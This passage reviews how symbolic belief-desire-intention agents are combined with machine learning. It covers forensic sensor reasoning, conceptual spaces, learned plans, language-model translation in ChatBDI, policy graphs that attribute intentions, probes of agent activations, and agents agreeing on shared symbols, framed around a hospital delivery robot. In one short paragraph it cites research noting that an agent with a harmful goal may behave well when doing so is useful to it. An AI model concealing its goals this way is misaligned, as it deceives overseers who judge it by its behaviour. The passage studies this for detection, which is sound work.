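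*An agent-based cognitive robot architecture* (Wei and Hindriks, 2013) proposes a design that separates machine learning from the agent's reasoning. A support vector machine, which is a conventional classifier, identifies objects in images, and a program in the agent language GOAL handles the knowledge, the goals and the choice of high-level actions. An engineer could replace the classifier with a better one without changing the program, as long as the new one produces the same predicates.

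*An ML-BDI Reasoner to Support Crime Investigation in Digital Forensics* (Deconto, Teixeira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a building's sensors to estimate whether people were in a room and how many. These estimates may later serve as evidence. A random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, makes each estimate and gives a confidence score. A Jason agent accepts the estimate if the confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise, the agent uses hand-written rules about the sensors that still work, or abstains. For each decision, it records the plan, the time, the forest's confidence and the state of the sensors, so that an investigator can check the decision afterwards.

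To test the system, Deconto and colleagues erased readings at random and simulated sensor failures. Over ten runs, the agent stepped in about 210 times per run, and about 75% of its answers were right. They conclude that the symbolic layer has "genuine corrective value", but their preliminary figures don't establish this. The forest made about 100 errors per run. If these all fell within the cases where the agent stepped in, the forest alone would have been right in about 53% of those cases, so the agent improved accuracy considerably. If the errors come from the whole test set, the gain could be much smaller, or even negative. The column that should give the agent's correct answers minus the forest's errors doesn't help, because its numbers don't match that subtraction. In the first run, 199 minus 133 is 66, but the table has 101. The results also leave out abstentions, since the right and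 wrong answers add up to all of the agent's interventions.

The record of decisions is useful regardless of how accurate the system is. For example, an investigator can see that the system used a fallback rule at 14:05 because the motion sensor was down, and can dispute that rule.

### A geometric layer between sensors and beliefs

A detector that outputs either "wet" or nothing doesn't show how close the case was to the cutoff. Brezolin and colleagues place a conceptual space, an idea from the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors, between the sensors and the beliefs. Each dimension of the space is a quality for comparing things, such as weight or brightness. Objects are points, and the closer two points are, the more similar the objects. A concept is a region or a set of regions, and its prototype is the most typical example.

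For the robot, one dimension might measure how shiny a floor is and another how even its reflections are, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the prototype of a wet floor is at (0.9, 0.2) and that of a polished floor is at (0.9, 0.9). A new floor at (0.8, 0.3) is 0.14 from "wet" and 0.61 from "polished", so "wet" is the better word. If the robot has measured only the shininess, the floor is 0.1 from both, and the robot should take a closer look before it forms a belief.

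Brezolin and colleagues built this into Jason with a guide for blind people in mind. In their example, an agent enters a hotel room and perceives the colour and position of an object. It compares the object with the prototypes of the candidate concepts, but even the smallest distance exceeds a set threshold, so it stores the two properties and leaves the object unrecognised. The failure to recognise the object triggers a plan to move closer, which can resolve the doubt. Once closer, the agent also perceives a rounded shape, the distance falls below the threshold, and it adds the belief that the object is an apple.

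The paper demonstrates the mechanism on this one example and gives no recognition rates. The program compares only the smallest distance with the threshold, so it would need another rule for the floor that is equally close to "wet" and "polished". Someone also has to choose the dimensions, and no threshold will help if the robot measures nothing that separates water from polish.

### Plans that the agent learns

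In the designs described so far, learning supplies beliefs and people write the plans. Bosello and Ricci, in *From Programming Agents to Educating Agents* (2019), let the agent learn some plans by trial and error. They call the programmed plans "hard" and the learned ones "soft". Either kind can start the other, and the agent treats both as ordinary intentions.

For each soft plan, the programmer specifies which beliefs the learning algorithm may use, which existing plans count as possible actions, when an attempt ends, and what earns a reward. In their test, an agent has to find its way to a target square on a grid of about 5 by 5. It uses its position as the observation and moves up, down, left or right. It gets 10 points at the target and loses a point for every other step. The algorithm, SARSA, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward for taking action a in situation s, and corrects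 it after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ and a′ are the next situation and action, α (0.26 in the test) sets the size of the correction, and γ (0.9) discounts later rewards. If the estimate for moving up is 2, the reward is −1 and the estimate for the next move is 6, the new estimate is 2 + 0.26 × (−1 + 5.4 − 2), or about 2.6. The agent learned a working policy in about 1,000 attempts, and its routes were close to the shortest after about 5,000. Bosello and Ricci stress that a problem this small tests whether the framework runs, not how well it performs or scales.

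The agent can also check how much reward it expects from a soft plan in its current situation, and use a hard plan instead if the expected reward is too low. The hospital could let the robot learn how to steer around beds while keeping a programmed plan for evacuations. But if the supervisor asks why the robot turned left at a bed, it can only name the soft plan it was following, because the estimates inside that plan are only numbers.

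In another method, the agent learns when to use each plan. *Machine Learning for Cognitive BDI Agents* (Erduran, 2023) describes work by Singh and colleagues, who gave each plan a decision tree in addition to its hand-written context. The tree learns from past successes and failures how likely the plan is to succeed in a given situation. For a plan called "cross fast", it might learn that failures occur when the floor is wet and the load is heavy. The supervisor can read the tree, but the tree combines only predicates that the agent already had.

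### Language models around a BDI core

The supervisor is unlikely to type formal notation such as `floor(b, wet)`. *Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) presents ChatBDI, which uses a language model to translate between ordinary sentences and the formal messages that Jason agents exchange, while the BDI program still makes the decisions.

ChatBDI first sends every agent extra plans for reporting its vocabulary, meaning the predicates in its beliefs and in the events and contexts of its plans. Suppose the supervisor then writes, "There's water on the floor in corridor B." A small model turns her sentence and each item of the robot's vocabulary into vectors, and ChatBDI picks the item closest to the sentence, perhaps floor(C, wet). If nothing is close enough, she gets a reply saying that the agent has not understood. Otherwise, a language model classifies her sentence as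 a statement, a question or a request for action, and fills in the slots to give floor(b, wet). The robot receives this like a message from any other agent and stores it with a label for its source, so a plan can treat the supervisor's report differently from the detector's.

In the other direction, the language model puts the agent's messages and plans into sentences. Gatti and colleagues tried ChatBDI on programs other people had written, making only small technical adjustments. In one, an auction among software agents, a human bidder joined through the chat and won with his second bid.

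They also measured translation into symbols, using 229 sentences from ten domains such as banking, cooking and house building.

| Step | Correct on average | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the closest vocabulary item | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Recognising a statement, question or request | 63.6% | over 90% |
| Producing the exact content | 25.2% | 45% |

Both the type of message and its content were right in only 17.5% of cases. The averages include weak models, and all the models were small enough to run on a laptop, so a stronger one might do much better. Gatti and colleagues also note that some errors involved only capitals and quotation marks, which simple clean-up code could correct. Left uncorrected, a capital letter can change a message's meaning. In AgentSpeak, the B in floor(B, wet) is a variable that matches any corridor, not the name of corridor B.

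The experiment didn't cover translation from symbols into sentences, which the supervisor relies on for explanations. Gatti and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may distort what the agent intends. If it leaves out "not emergency" when describing the plan for wet floors, she will expect the robot to slow down in an emergency too.

A language model could also suggest the agent's beliefs and plans. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) allows this if explicit rules govern which suggestions the agent adopts and when it drops them. One rule might require a feasibility check or a person's approval before a goal becomes an intention. Another might stop a plan once a sensor reading contradicts its assumptions.

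Other systems use the three mental terms without such rules. In the social simulation of *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), a language model takes belief, desire and intention as inputs, together with a memory and a description of the simulated person's social position, and outputs the action. The belief may well influence the action, but the formula doesn't guarantee that the action follows from it. Gatti and colleagues likewise note that prompts inspired by BDI don't amount to BDI agents.

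### Which parts of the cycle researchers have worked on

Agiollo and Omicini surveyed 98 papers and grouped them by the parts of the BDI cycle they cover, counting some papers under more than one part. Coverage is very uneven, and 81 of the papers deal with representing beliefs, planning, or both.

| Part of the cycle | Papers |
|---|---|
| Representing beliefs | 46 |
| Revising beliefs | 7 |
| Generating options | 0 |
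| Filtering intentions | 3 |
| Planning | 62 |

Even the seven papers on belief revision mostly turn sensor output into beliefs without resolving conflicts between those beliefs. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers avoid these steps because they require verifiable output, which most learned models don't provide. Some of the low numbers may be reasonable, though. If a short hand-written rule can filter the robot's intentions, replacing it with a network would make the robot harder to check and might bring no benefit.

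Half of the surveyed papers (50) use language models. The survey includes any agent whose parts resemble the BDI cycle, so these papers don't necessarily describe BDI agents. ReAct, for example, makes a language model alternate between written reasoning and actions, and the survey counts its text as beliefs. Most plans in the language-model papers are also plain text, which existing tools for checking agent programs can't process.

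Only 38 papers come with public code, and 31 of those use language models, so only seven of the 48 papers without language models have it. Only 25 of the 98 systems can update their learned models while in use. In the others, a detector trained before the hospital laid new flooring would keep producing beliefs about the new floor, and the symbolic program would keep acting on them.

### Who supplies the predicates?

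The most serious objection to counting BDI layers as translation is that a programmer usually chooses the predicates. Someone decided that the robot should have a predicate for wet floors, trained a detector for it and wrote plans that use it. The robot has no beliefs about a pattern for which nobody wrote a predicate. In Bosello and Ricci's system, the programmer names the observations, actions and rewards. Brezolin and colleagues' agent compares objects with concepts from a specification file, and ChatBDI matches sentences with the vocabulary it finds in the agent's code. These layers use an existing vocabulary, whereas rule extraction and concept discovery try to extract one from a network.

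There are partial exceptions. *A Hybrid Connectionist and BDI Architecture for Modeling* (Kumar, 1998) describes an agent that acquires rules for quick reactions from the bottom up, and Singh and colleagues' decision trees find conditions that no programmer wrote. Agiollo and Omicini propose that agents extend their beliefs through inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit positive and negative examples. Most of these methods produce new combinations of existing words. To give the robot a new word, an engineer could register a concept found in the detector's activations as a predicate. The BDI layer would then use the concept but would not have discovered it.

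In return, the layer's explanations are more faithful than a surrogate model's. When a BDI robot gives "the floor is wet" as its reason for slowing down, that belief did trigger the plan, and if an engineer deletes the belief, the plan doesn't start. The explanation is faithful only from the belief onwards, because the detector that produced the belief may have reacted to a yellow sign rather than to the floor itself. To check this, the supervisor can apply the methods for testing concepts inside a network to that single detector instead of a whole policy.

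Agiollo and Omicini defend mental terms on engineering grounds. They take up a warning by Ricci and colleagues against "eliminativism", the view that designers can drop notions such as belief and goal once they understand the lower-level machinery. They worry that a system without these notions offers no obvious place to check what it treats as true or what it has committed to. Bordini and colleagues add that goals let designers decide how much learning to allow for each one. The programmer supplies the plan where safety rules or regulations prescribe a procedure, and the agent may learn its own plans for other goals.

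Engineers can also formally verify a symbolic program. They might prove that the robot never exceeds 0.4 metres per second while it believes that the floor beneath it is wet and knows of no emergency. Because this guarantee depends on the robot's belief, it would not cover wet floors that the robot fails to recognise. With the detector from the earlier example, that would be 5 of every 50 wet floors.

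Agiollo and Omicini concede that leaving out the mental terms may do no harm in simple systems with few agents, and that agents built directly on language models perform remarkably well. They don't compare the same system with and without a BDI layer, so their case for the layer rests on general experience with software design. It is most convincing for a hospital, where somebody is responsible for what the robot did and will want to know whether an error came from the detector, the plan or the message.

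The hospital's current robot can't provide this because its network maps camera images directly to wheel speeds, with no list of beliefs in between. A BDI layer would have to replace part of that network before the layer's beliefs could control the wheels.

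## Can beliefs, desires and intentions be read from an agent that was only trained?

The delivery robot's network contains no list of beliefs or goals, but the hospital's staff will probably talk as if it did. When the robot heads for its charger with a low battery, a nurse will say that it wants to recharge. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) turns such remarks into hypotheses and tests them against records of what an agent does. The paper starts from the way people explain one another's actions. A cook who is asked why she put a pot on the hob will say that she wants pasta carbonara, not that the hob was free.

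### Counting what the agent does

A policy graph summarises an agent's behaviour, and an observer can build one without examining the inside of the network. She first chooses a few predicates and uses them to describe every recorded situation. For the robot, these might be "battery low", "carrying a load" and the robot's location. All situations with the same description become one node of the graph, even if their camera images differ.

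Then she counts. Suppose the records contain 100 occasions on which the robot was in corridor B with a low battery and no load. If it drove straight to the charger on 60 of them and took the lift on 40, the graph assigns these actions probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. In general, it stores

P(a | s) and P(s′ | s, a)

where the first is the chance of action a under description s, and the second is the chance that description s′ comes next. It also stores P(s), the share of time the agent spends in s. Every number comes from recorded events that the observer can look up.

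The calculations assume that what happens next depends only on the current description, not on how the agent got there. This assumption can fail. For example, if lift rides that start in corridor B always end at the charger, and an equal number of rides from the laundry never do, the graph will give the lift a 0.5 chance of leading to the charger wherever the ride started. A predicate for where the robot came from would fix this, but it would split the records into more descriptions with fewer observations each.

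People usually write the predicates by hand (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). A decision-tree algorithm can generate them instead, but its cut-offs may mean nothing to people, as Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues warn in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024), an earlier and longer version of the work. The paper leaves agents that take images as input to future research, so the hospital would need separate detectors to describe the robot's camera frames.

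### From desires to intentions

In this method, a desire is a hypothesis that pairs a set of descriptions S_d with an action a_d that the agent supposedly wants to take when one of those descriptions applies. A robot's desire to recharge, for example, could be represented as docking whenever its battery is low and it is at the charger. If the robot is often at the charger with a low battery and never docks, the hypothesis is wrong.

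Most of the time the robot is somewhere else, and the desire alone explains nothing about what it does there. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore define the intention to fulfil desire d from situation s as the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil it:

I_d(s) = sum over all paths from s into S_d of P(path) × P(a_d | end of path)

In corridor B, the robot goes straight to the charger with probability 0.6 and to the lift with probability 0.4. From the lift it reaches the charger with probability 0.5 and otherwise doesn't charge at all. If it always docks on arrival, its intention to charge is

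I(corridor B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

The program works backwards from the charger, which it gives a score of 1. It passes 0.6 of this score to the corridor and 0.5 to the lift, and then passes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from the lift to the corridor. Real graphs contain loops, so the program stops following a path once its contribution falls below a cutoff, usually 0.0001.

The scores partly depend on the cutoff, which acts as a hidden time limit by dropping long paths, each of which is very unlikely. The formula itself has no time limit, and a robot that charges every night will eventually reach its charger from anywhere in the hospital. Without the cutoff, its intention to charge would be close to 1 all day.

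The observer also sets a commitment threshold C, and attributes an intention only where the score reaches it. A higher C makes her attributions more reliable but lets her make fewer of them. Suppose the robot spends 10% of its time in corridor B with a low battery (score 0.8), 8% in the lift (0.5) and 2% at the charger (1). With C at 0.5, she can attribute the intention to charge 20% of the time, and the robot fulfils it in 70% of those cases. With C at 0.7, the lift no longer qualifies, so she can attribute the intention only 12% of the time, but the robot fulfils it in 83% of those cases.

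### Asking what, why and how

"What do you intend to do?" returns every desire whose score reaches the threshold. For corridor B, the answer is "charge (0.8)".

To answer "Why did you do that?", the method compares each desire's score before and after the action. Driving straight to the charger raises the score for charging from 0.8 to 1, so the desire to charge explains the action. Taking the lift lowers that score to 0.5. If no other listed desire gains from the lift, the method treats the choice as unintentional, and the observer may want to look for a desire she has missed. An action that lowers a score on average can still count as a gamble if there is some chance it will raise the score.

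The answer to "How will you do it?" is a path through the graph. The simple method for finding it always moves to the next situation with the highest score, which is optimistic. Another method samples paths using the graph's probabilities and also returns paths where the score falls below the threshold.

### Soup and street traffic

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen. The agents have to put three onions in a pot, wait, scoop the soup into a dish and deliver it. Most agents had learned by trial and error, with a reward only for delivery. The researchers recorded 1,500 episodes and proposed three kinds of desire: putting an onion in an empty pot, adding one to a pot already in use, and serving soup.

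The results depended heavily on the agent. With a threshold of 0.5, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues could attribute an intention to one agent 77% of the time, with a 91% chance that the agent would fulfil it. In a more cramped kitchen, they could attribute an intention to the agents that specialised in serving only 15% of the time, because these agents seemed to be idle for most of the game.

A small change in the threshold can determine whether an intention is attributed to an agent. In one situation, an agent holds a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, and its intention to serve is 0.505, barely above the threshold. With a threshold of 0.51, the "what" question would have returned nothing. The graph gives a sensible plan: take the soup, move right, move down, deliver. But the agent's partner, which imitates human players, often picks up a dish at the same moment and then gets stuck with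 it. According to Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, the first agent often gives up serving in such cases and leaves it to the partner.

In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) applied the method to 830 recorded city drives of about twenty seconds each. They described each moment with eleven predicates, such as speed and whether a pedestrian was ahead, and wrote lists of safe and unsafe desires.

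| Desire | Attributed (% of time) | Fulfilled once attributed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 75.7 | 92.0 |
| Any safe desire | 75.4 | 91.6 |
| Any unsafe desire | 6.2 | 85.9 |
| Let a pedestrian cross at a crosswalk | 1.0 | 83.6 |
| Ignore a stop sign | 3.2 | 90.2 |

The first row is less impressive than it looks, because most of it comes from "lane keeping". A car fulfils that by going straight, accelerating or braking while it is aligned with its lane, so almost any ordinary driving would qualify. "Ignore a stop sign" covers every action near a sign except braking and stopping, so a car that rolls on for half a second before it brakes would fulfil it. Montese and colleagues call the car autonomous but also mention its driver, so the recordings may not show a trained policy.

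The method can give a poor explanation when the list of desires lacks the right one. In one scene from the drives, another car cuts in and the recorded car brakes. The method's explanation is that braking furthers a lane change to the left, with a 20% chance of raising that intention by 0.008. Montese and colleagues suspect that the real reason was something like avoiding a collision, which wasn't on their list. The same scene also helped them find an error in the map. The intention to change lanes appeared later than the manoeuvre itself, and they traced the delay to a missing lane divider.

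### What a high score can hide

The 91% and 92% figures were calculated from the graphs by averaging only the scores that reached the threshold, C. With C at 0.5, they can't fall below 50%, whatever the agent does. An agent that picked its actions at random also scored high on reliability in Overcooked, because in a few situations random moves soon fulfil a desire. It spent less than 0.1% of its time in those situations, so its low coverage revealed that it was acting at random.

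A separate test of the graph is to build a copy of the agent that chooses actions using the graph's probabilities, and let it play. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did this with four sets of predicates. In the kitchen where the agents have to pass items over a counter, the agent trained with the human-like partner averaged 108 points. Judging by the table of results, its copy scored nothing with either of the two sets that left out the partner's location, and about as much as the original with the other two. The intention measures for this agent hardly differed between the four sets, so they can look equally good whether or not the graph has captured what the agent needs to play.

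Montese (2026), in *Explaining Agent Intentions*, points out that the score is also ambiguous because it mixes what the agent tries to do with what its surroundings make easy. She proposes also computing a "potential intention", the highest score the agent could reach if it chose every action to fulfil the desire, though this work is still in progress. In corridor B the potential intention is 1 because the robot could always drive straight to the charger, so its actual score of 0.8 shows that it sometimes chooses not to. If it always tried the direct way but found a locked door on a fifth of its trips, both scores would be 0.8. The comparison can't settle every case. If every route leads past the charger and docking is automatic, the two scores are equal even for a robot that drives at random.

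### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of talking this way. Someone who takes what he called the intentional stance towards a system treats it as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy reliably predicts a wide variety of its behaviour, even if nothing inside the system looks like a sentence.

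Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues argue more modestly that, because people already attribute intentions to opaque agents, each attribution should come with a measure of how often it holds. They concede that such attributions may be formally wrong and can be dangerous, especially after only a few observations.

As with extracted rules, predicting a network's behavior well doesn't show what the network computes. Two robots could produce the same policy graph even if one represents where the charger is and works out a route, while the other has only learned to turn left at a certain poster when its battery is low. Both would score 0.8 in corridor B, and the nurse would say that both want to recharge.

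A defender of the stance can reply that the observer should move the charger. The first robot finds it again, while the second drives to an empty wall, so the new records no longer support the same attribution. On this view, the truth of an attribution depends on the whole pattern of behaviour, including behaviour in situations nobody has arranged yet. That seems a fair answer for most purposes, and an outside auditor may have no access to the network anyway. But it requires experiments, because a policy graph built from past records can't predict what follows an action the agent never took. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest deliberately exploring such actions.

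Experiments on an agent's behaviour have limits too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. An agent with a harmful goal may also behave well when doing so is useful to it. The paper therefore combines behavioural tests with an analysis of internal representations.

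### Looking for beliefs and plans

Beliefs are the weakest part of the policy graph. The "how" answer describes what the agent believes will happen using the observer's counts of what did happen, so the graph cannot represent a false belief. If the robot drives past a free charger because its network represents the charger as occupied, the graph only records a lower intention to charge.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a model that represents agents' beliefs separately. The model predicts where each agent is going from its movements among 24 places, some of which the agent may wrongly believe to be open or closed. When the researchers changed the model's belief entry for an agent's goal to "closed", the predicted probability of that goal fell. The effect was small but reliable, including for agents that were new to the model. This shows that the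 model's predictions depend on its belief entries, but not whether anything inside the observed agents corresponds to those entries.

To find out, researchers have to look at the agent's activations, typically by training a probe to read a belief or a plan from them. A probe is a small classifier like those that produce concept vectors. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for an agent that learned a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error. For each square of the board, a probe predicts whether the agent will step there next and in which direction, and together these predictions form a route. The researchers then added the pattern for "never step here" to the activations for certain squares and examined how the predicted route changed. This is much closer to finding an intention than counting moves is, because researchers can read the plan before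 the agent carries it out and can alter it.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) estimates an agent's beliefs from its activations and from what it reports, and infers its preferences from its behaviour. In the experiments, editing activations from which a probe could easily read the agent's beliefs changed its choice of action much less than editing its written reasoning did. As with concept vectors, the network may make little use of what a probe can read, although a weak effect could also mean that it stores the same information elsewhere.

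The paper separates three causes of a poor action: the agent represents the situation wrongly, it prefers a bad outcome, or its beliefs and preferences don't determine what it does. Suppose a probe reads "occupied" when the robot drives past a free charger. An engineer could change the activations the probe reads to "free" and have the robot approach the charger again under the same conditions. If the robot now docks, a false belief was probably the cause. If it still drives past, she has to check its preferences, or whether this belief affects its driving.

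## How do agents that learned separately come to use a symbol alike?

An engineer who has named the first robot's activation pattern for "wet floor" still has to get the second robot to use that name for the same corridors. The robots' makers can define the word in advance, or the robots can develop a shared usage by exchanging signals. The robots could also pass activations to each other instead of words.

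### Measuring agreement

Suppose both robots label the same 100 corridors, and each calls ten of them wet. Their labels match in 90 corridors, of which both call 85 dry and only five wet. Each robot also calls five corridors wet that the other calls dry. By the second robot's standard, half of the first robot's warnings are false alarms.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the matches that would occur by chance:

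κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share expected if each robot assigned labels at random but used each label as often as it actually did. Both robots would then label the same corridor "wet" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases and "dry" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each robot had labeled 50 corridors "wet" and their labels had still matched in 90, they would have agreed on 45 wet corridors and kappa would be 0.80.

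The robots can have a high kappa and still be wrong. If both mistake glare for water in the same corridors, kappa is 1. Kappa also measures their agreement only in the corridors tested.

### Adopting or mapping an ontology

Celino and colleagues define sharing knowledge as having a common conceptual model of the domain, such as an ontology. The hospital could require every manufacturer to use the same one. Industry has long had this problem. Devices from one manufacturer could often communicate only with each other, according to *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025). This led to the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, a consortium that writes standards for communication between agents.

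Zuppiroli and colleagues' BDI Ontology supplies common terms for beliefs, desires, intentions, plans and the reasons behind them. They designed it around 18 questions that a description of an agent should answer, such as which beliefs motivated a desire, what justifies a belief, and when the belief held. With these terms, the first robot could report that from 14:05 to 14:20 it believed corridor B was wet, based on its camera. The second robot's software could then identify this as an expired belief rather than a goal. Zuppiroli and colleagues also connected the ontology to SEMAS, a reasoning platform that converts facts in a standard web format into an agent's beliefs and back.

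An ontology can also make plans more general. Zuppiroli and colleagues describe an earlier extension of the agent language AgentSpeak that lets an agent find a plan through the relations between concepts. If the ontology lists "wet floor" as a kind of "slippery floor", a robot with a plan for slippery floors can use that plan on a wet floor.

But the BDI Ontology is independent of any domain, so the hospital would need another ontology for terms such as "wet floor". Each manufacturer would still have to supply its own detector, as with extracted rules that use an ontology, so two robots could have a kappa of 0.44 even with identical ontologies.

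If both manufacturers already have ontologies, the robots need a mapping that pairs terms from the two and gives the relation between them, for example that one term is broader than the other. One robot proposes a pair, perhaps because the names or definitions are similar, and the other accepts it, rejects it or proposes a different one. They can test each proposal on cases that both have seen.

For example, the first robot might apply "wet" to ten corridors. The second robot has no such term, but it applies "puddle" to four of the ten and "damp" to the other six, as well as to two corridors that the first robot calls dry. The robots can accept "every puddle is wet" but not "everything damp is wet". A report of a puddle then translates into "wet" without error. In reverse, "wet" becomes "puddle or damp", which may not be enough for the second robot to choose its speed. The mapping is also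 based on only 12 corridors, and another corridor may contradict it.

### Settling on words through games

Luc Steels, the roboticist who declared the grounding problem solved, had agents build a vocabulary through repeated language games. In a simple naming game, two agents meet in front of an object and one of them acts as the speaker. If it has no word for the object, it invents one. If the hearer already has the word, both delete any other words they have for that object. If not, the hearer adds the word to its list. Here is one possible course of the game for four robots, A to D, and one wet floor:

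| Round | Speaker | Hearer | Word | Does the hearer have it? | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | bako | No | B adds "bako" |
| 2 | C | D | timu | No | D adds "timu" |
| 3 | B | D | bako | No | D now has both words |
| 4 | D | A | bako | Yes | D deletes "timu" |
| 5 | A | C | bako | No | C now has both words |
| 6 | C | B | bako | Yes | C deletes "timu" |

After six rounds, all four robots use "bako". If D had picked "timu" in round 4, the robots might have settled on that word instead. Vera (2026) notes in *Lexical Consensus* that in models of such games, whole populations have converged on a vocabulary without central control.

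This version assumes that both robots know which object the speaker means, but in the guessing game the hearer has to work that out. Both agents see the same scene. The speaker picks one object, looks for a category that sets it apart from the rest, and sends its word for that category. The hearer looks up its own meaning for the word and points to the object that fits best, and the speaker indicates whether the choice was right. After a success, each agent raises the score of the word-meaning pairing it used and lowers the scores of competing pairings. After a failure, each agent lowers the score of the pairing it used, and the hearer can store a new meaning that fits the object the speaker picked.

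Two robots can win this game for a long time while using the same word to mean different things. If the speaker uses "bako" for water and the hearer uses it for yellow signs, the hearer still points to the right corridor whenever the wet corridor is also the only one with a yellow sign.

Neural networks can play a similar game. A sender network receives an image and outputs one or more symbols from a fixed set. A receiver network gets the symbols and several images, and must pick the image the sender received. Training adjusts both networks to increase the share of correct picks. The symbols mean nothing at first, and the code the networks develop is called emergent communication.

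Such codes can work perfectly without being readable to people. With 100 corridors and 100 symbols, the sender could give each corridor its own symbol. The receiver would always pick correctly, but no symbol would mean "wet", and the code would be useless for a new corridor. A symbol could also stand for a mixture of brightness and camera angle that no person would think of. Training does not penalise either code, because the score counts only correct picks. Ramesh and Li (2025), in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, report that agents still have difficulty learning meaningful languages from scratch, even when they train together.

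### Nonsense words and a shared image encoder

Vera avoids unreadable codes by giving the agents the words. These are nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy", "mimsy" and "vorpal", and the agents learn from examples which images each word applies to. All the agents use the same image encoder, DINOv2-small, which turns each image into a vector of 384 numbers and doesn't change during the experiment. In the simplest design, an agent averages the vectors of its examples for each word, then gives a new image the word with the closest average. With five examples each of frogs, horses and ships, one agent named 59 of 60 new images correctly.

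Vera then gave several agents different examples and had them name the same images. If at least 70% of the agents chose the same word for an image, the group accepted that word. The agents received feedback from these decisions in only one of the two conditions.

| Measure | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Images that all agents named alike | 97.8% | 93.3% |
| Correct group decisions on new images | 100% | 98.3% |
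| Normalised mutual information | 0.988 | 0.966 |

The last measure guards against empty agreement. If every agent called every image "slithy", they would agree completely, but the word would tell a listener nothing about the image. Write H(L) for the uncertainty about which word an agent will use, and H(L|X) for the uncertainty that remains once the image is known. The measure is

NMI = (H(L) − H(L|X)) / H(L)

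The score is 1 if the image determines which word the agents use, and Vera sets it to 0 if the agents use only one word. It would also be 1 if all the agents swapped "slithy" and "vorpal", so Vera separately checks whether the words are correct.

The agents agreed almost as well without feedback as with it. Vera attributes this to their shared encoder and acknowledges that scores so close to the maximum left little room for feedback to help. The study's main limitation for the hospital is that the agents shared an encoder, while the hospital's two robots have different networks.

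The study is more informative about which words are easy to learn. Vera also taught words that each covered two categories, and tested them in sets of three words, where guessing would be right a third of the time. Agents using averages named 94% of images correctly when each word covered one category, 85% when it covered two similar ones, 65% when the two were moderately different and 53% when they were very different. Vera describes the last figure as approaching chance, although it is well above 33%.

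"Similar" could mean similar in appearance or in meaning, so Vera separated the two in a larger set of 100 categories. Accuracy was about 88% for pairs that looked alike and 82% for pairs that didn't, whether or not their meanings were related. That could be a problem for "slippery", which groups water, fresh polish and ice because people fall on them, even though they may look quite different to a camera.

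Vera also reversed the task and had agents pick an image for a word. When the wrong images looked similar to the right one, agents using averages were right only 47% of the time, even for single categories. So an agent that names most images correctly may still do badly when someone asks it to find an example.

Agreement on words hardly changed how the agents represented the categories. Different agents' averages for the same word moved only 0.0015 closer together on the study's distance scale. Vera then gave each agent an adjustable layer on top of the encoder, and the agents ended up further apart with group feedback (0.058) than with random feedback (0.039). This suggests that agents can learn to use a word alike without representing its meaning more similarly.

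### Passing activations instead of words

A message in words leaves out most of what a network has computed, so Ramesh and Li had one language model pass activations to another instead. They ran model A on its text up to layer 26 and took the activation vector at the last word or word fragment. They paused model B at the same layer, replaced its last vector with A's, and let B finish its answer.

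In one test, only model A read that Alice was at the Acropolis, and model B had to say which country she was in. With two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, B answered 2% of such questions correctly without help, 77% with a written message from A and 83% with A's activation. A single model that read everything answered 86% correctly. Ramesh and Li also compared sharing activations with a written debate between two different Llama models on seven sets of 100 questions. Sharing activations did better on five sets, equally well on law and worse on school mathematics (64% against 75%). It used less than a quarter of the computation that debate did.

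A better score doesn't prove that the receiver used what the sender knew. In *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this for systems that pass on a key-value cache, the internal numbers a language model stores for text it has already processed. They gave the receiver the cache from a different question, which should lower accuracy if the content matters.

In another test, only the sender saw the facts, which were four made-up pairs of names and code words. The receiver had to say which name went with a given code word. With the right cache, one model answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs. With a cache that contained no relevant facts, it got 23 to 25% right, about the same as guessing. With the cache from another question, it usually gave the answer that fitted that cache.

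On ordinary mathematics and science questions, which the receiver could also read, the wrong cache did almost no harm. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered the same model's score by 14.7 percentage points, while using a cache from the wrong question lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver evidently benefited from having some normal cache, not from what the sender had computed about that question. A warning passed between the robots as activations should therefore be tested in corridors that the second robot hasn't seen.

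Most of these systems need identical or closely related models. *Agent Primitives* (2026) restricts its experiments to agents running the same language model, and the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026) notes that a model receiving another's hidden activations must have a similar architecture. Otherwise, someone has to train a translator between the models. Cheng and colleagues tested one released translator between two versions of the Qwen model and detected no transfer of facts that only the sender had.

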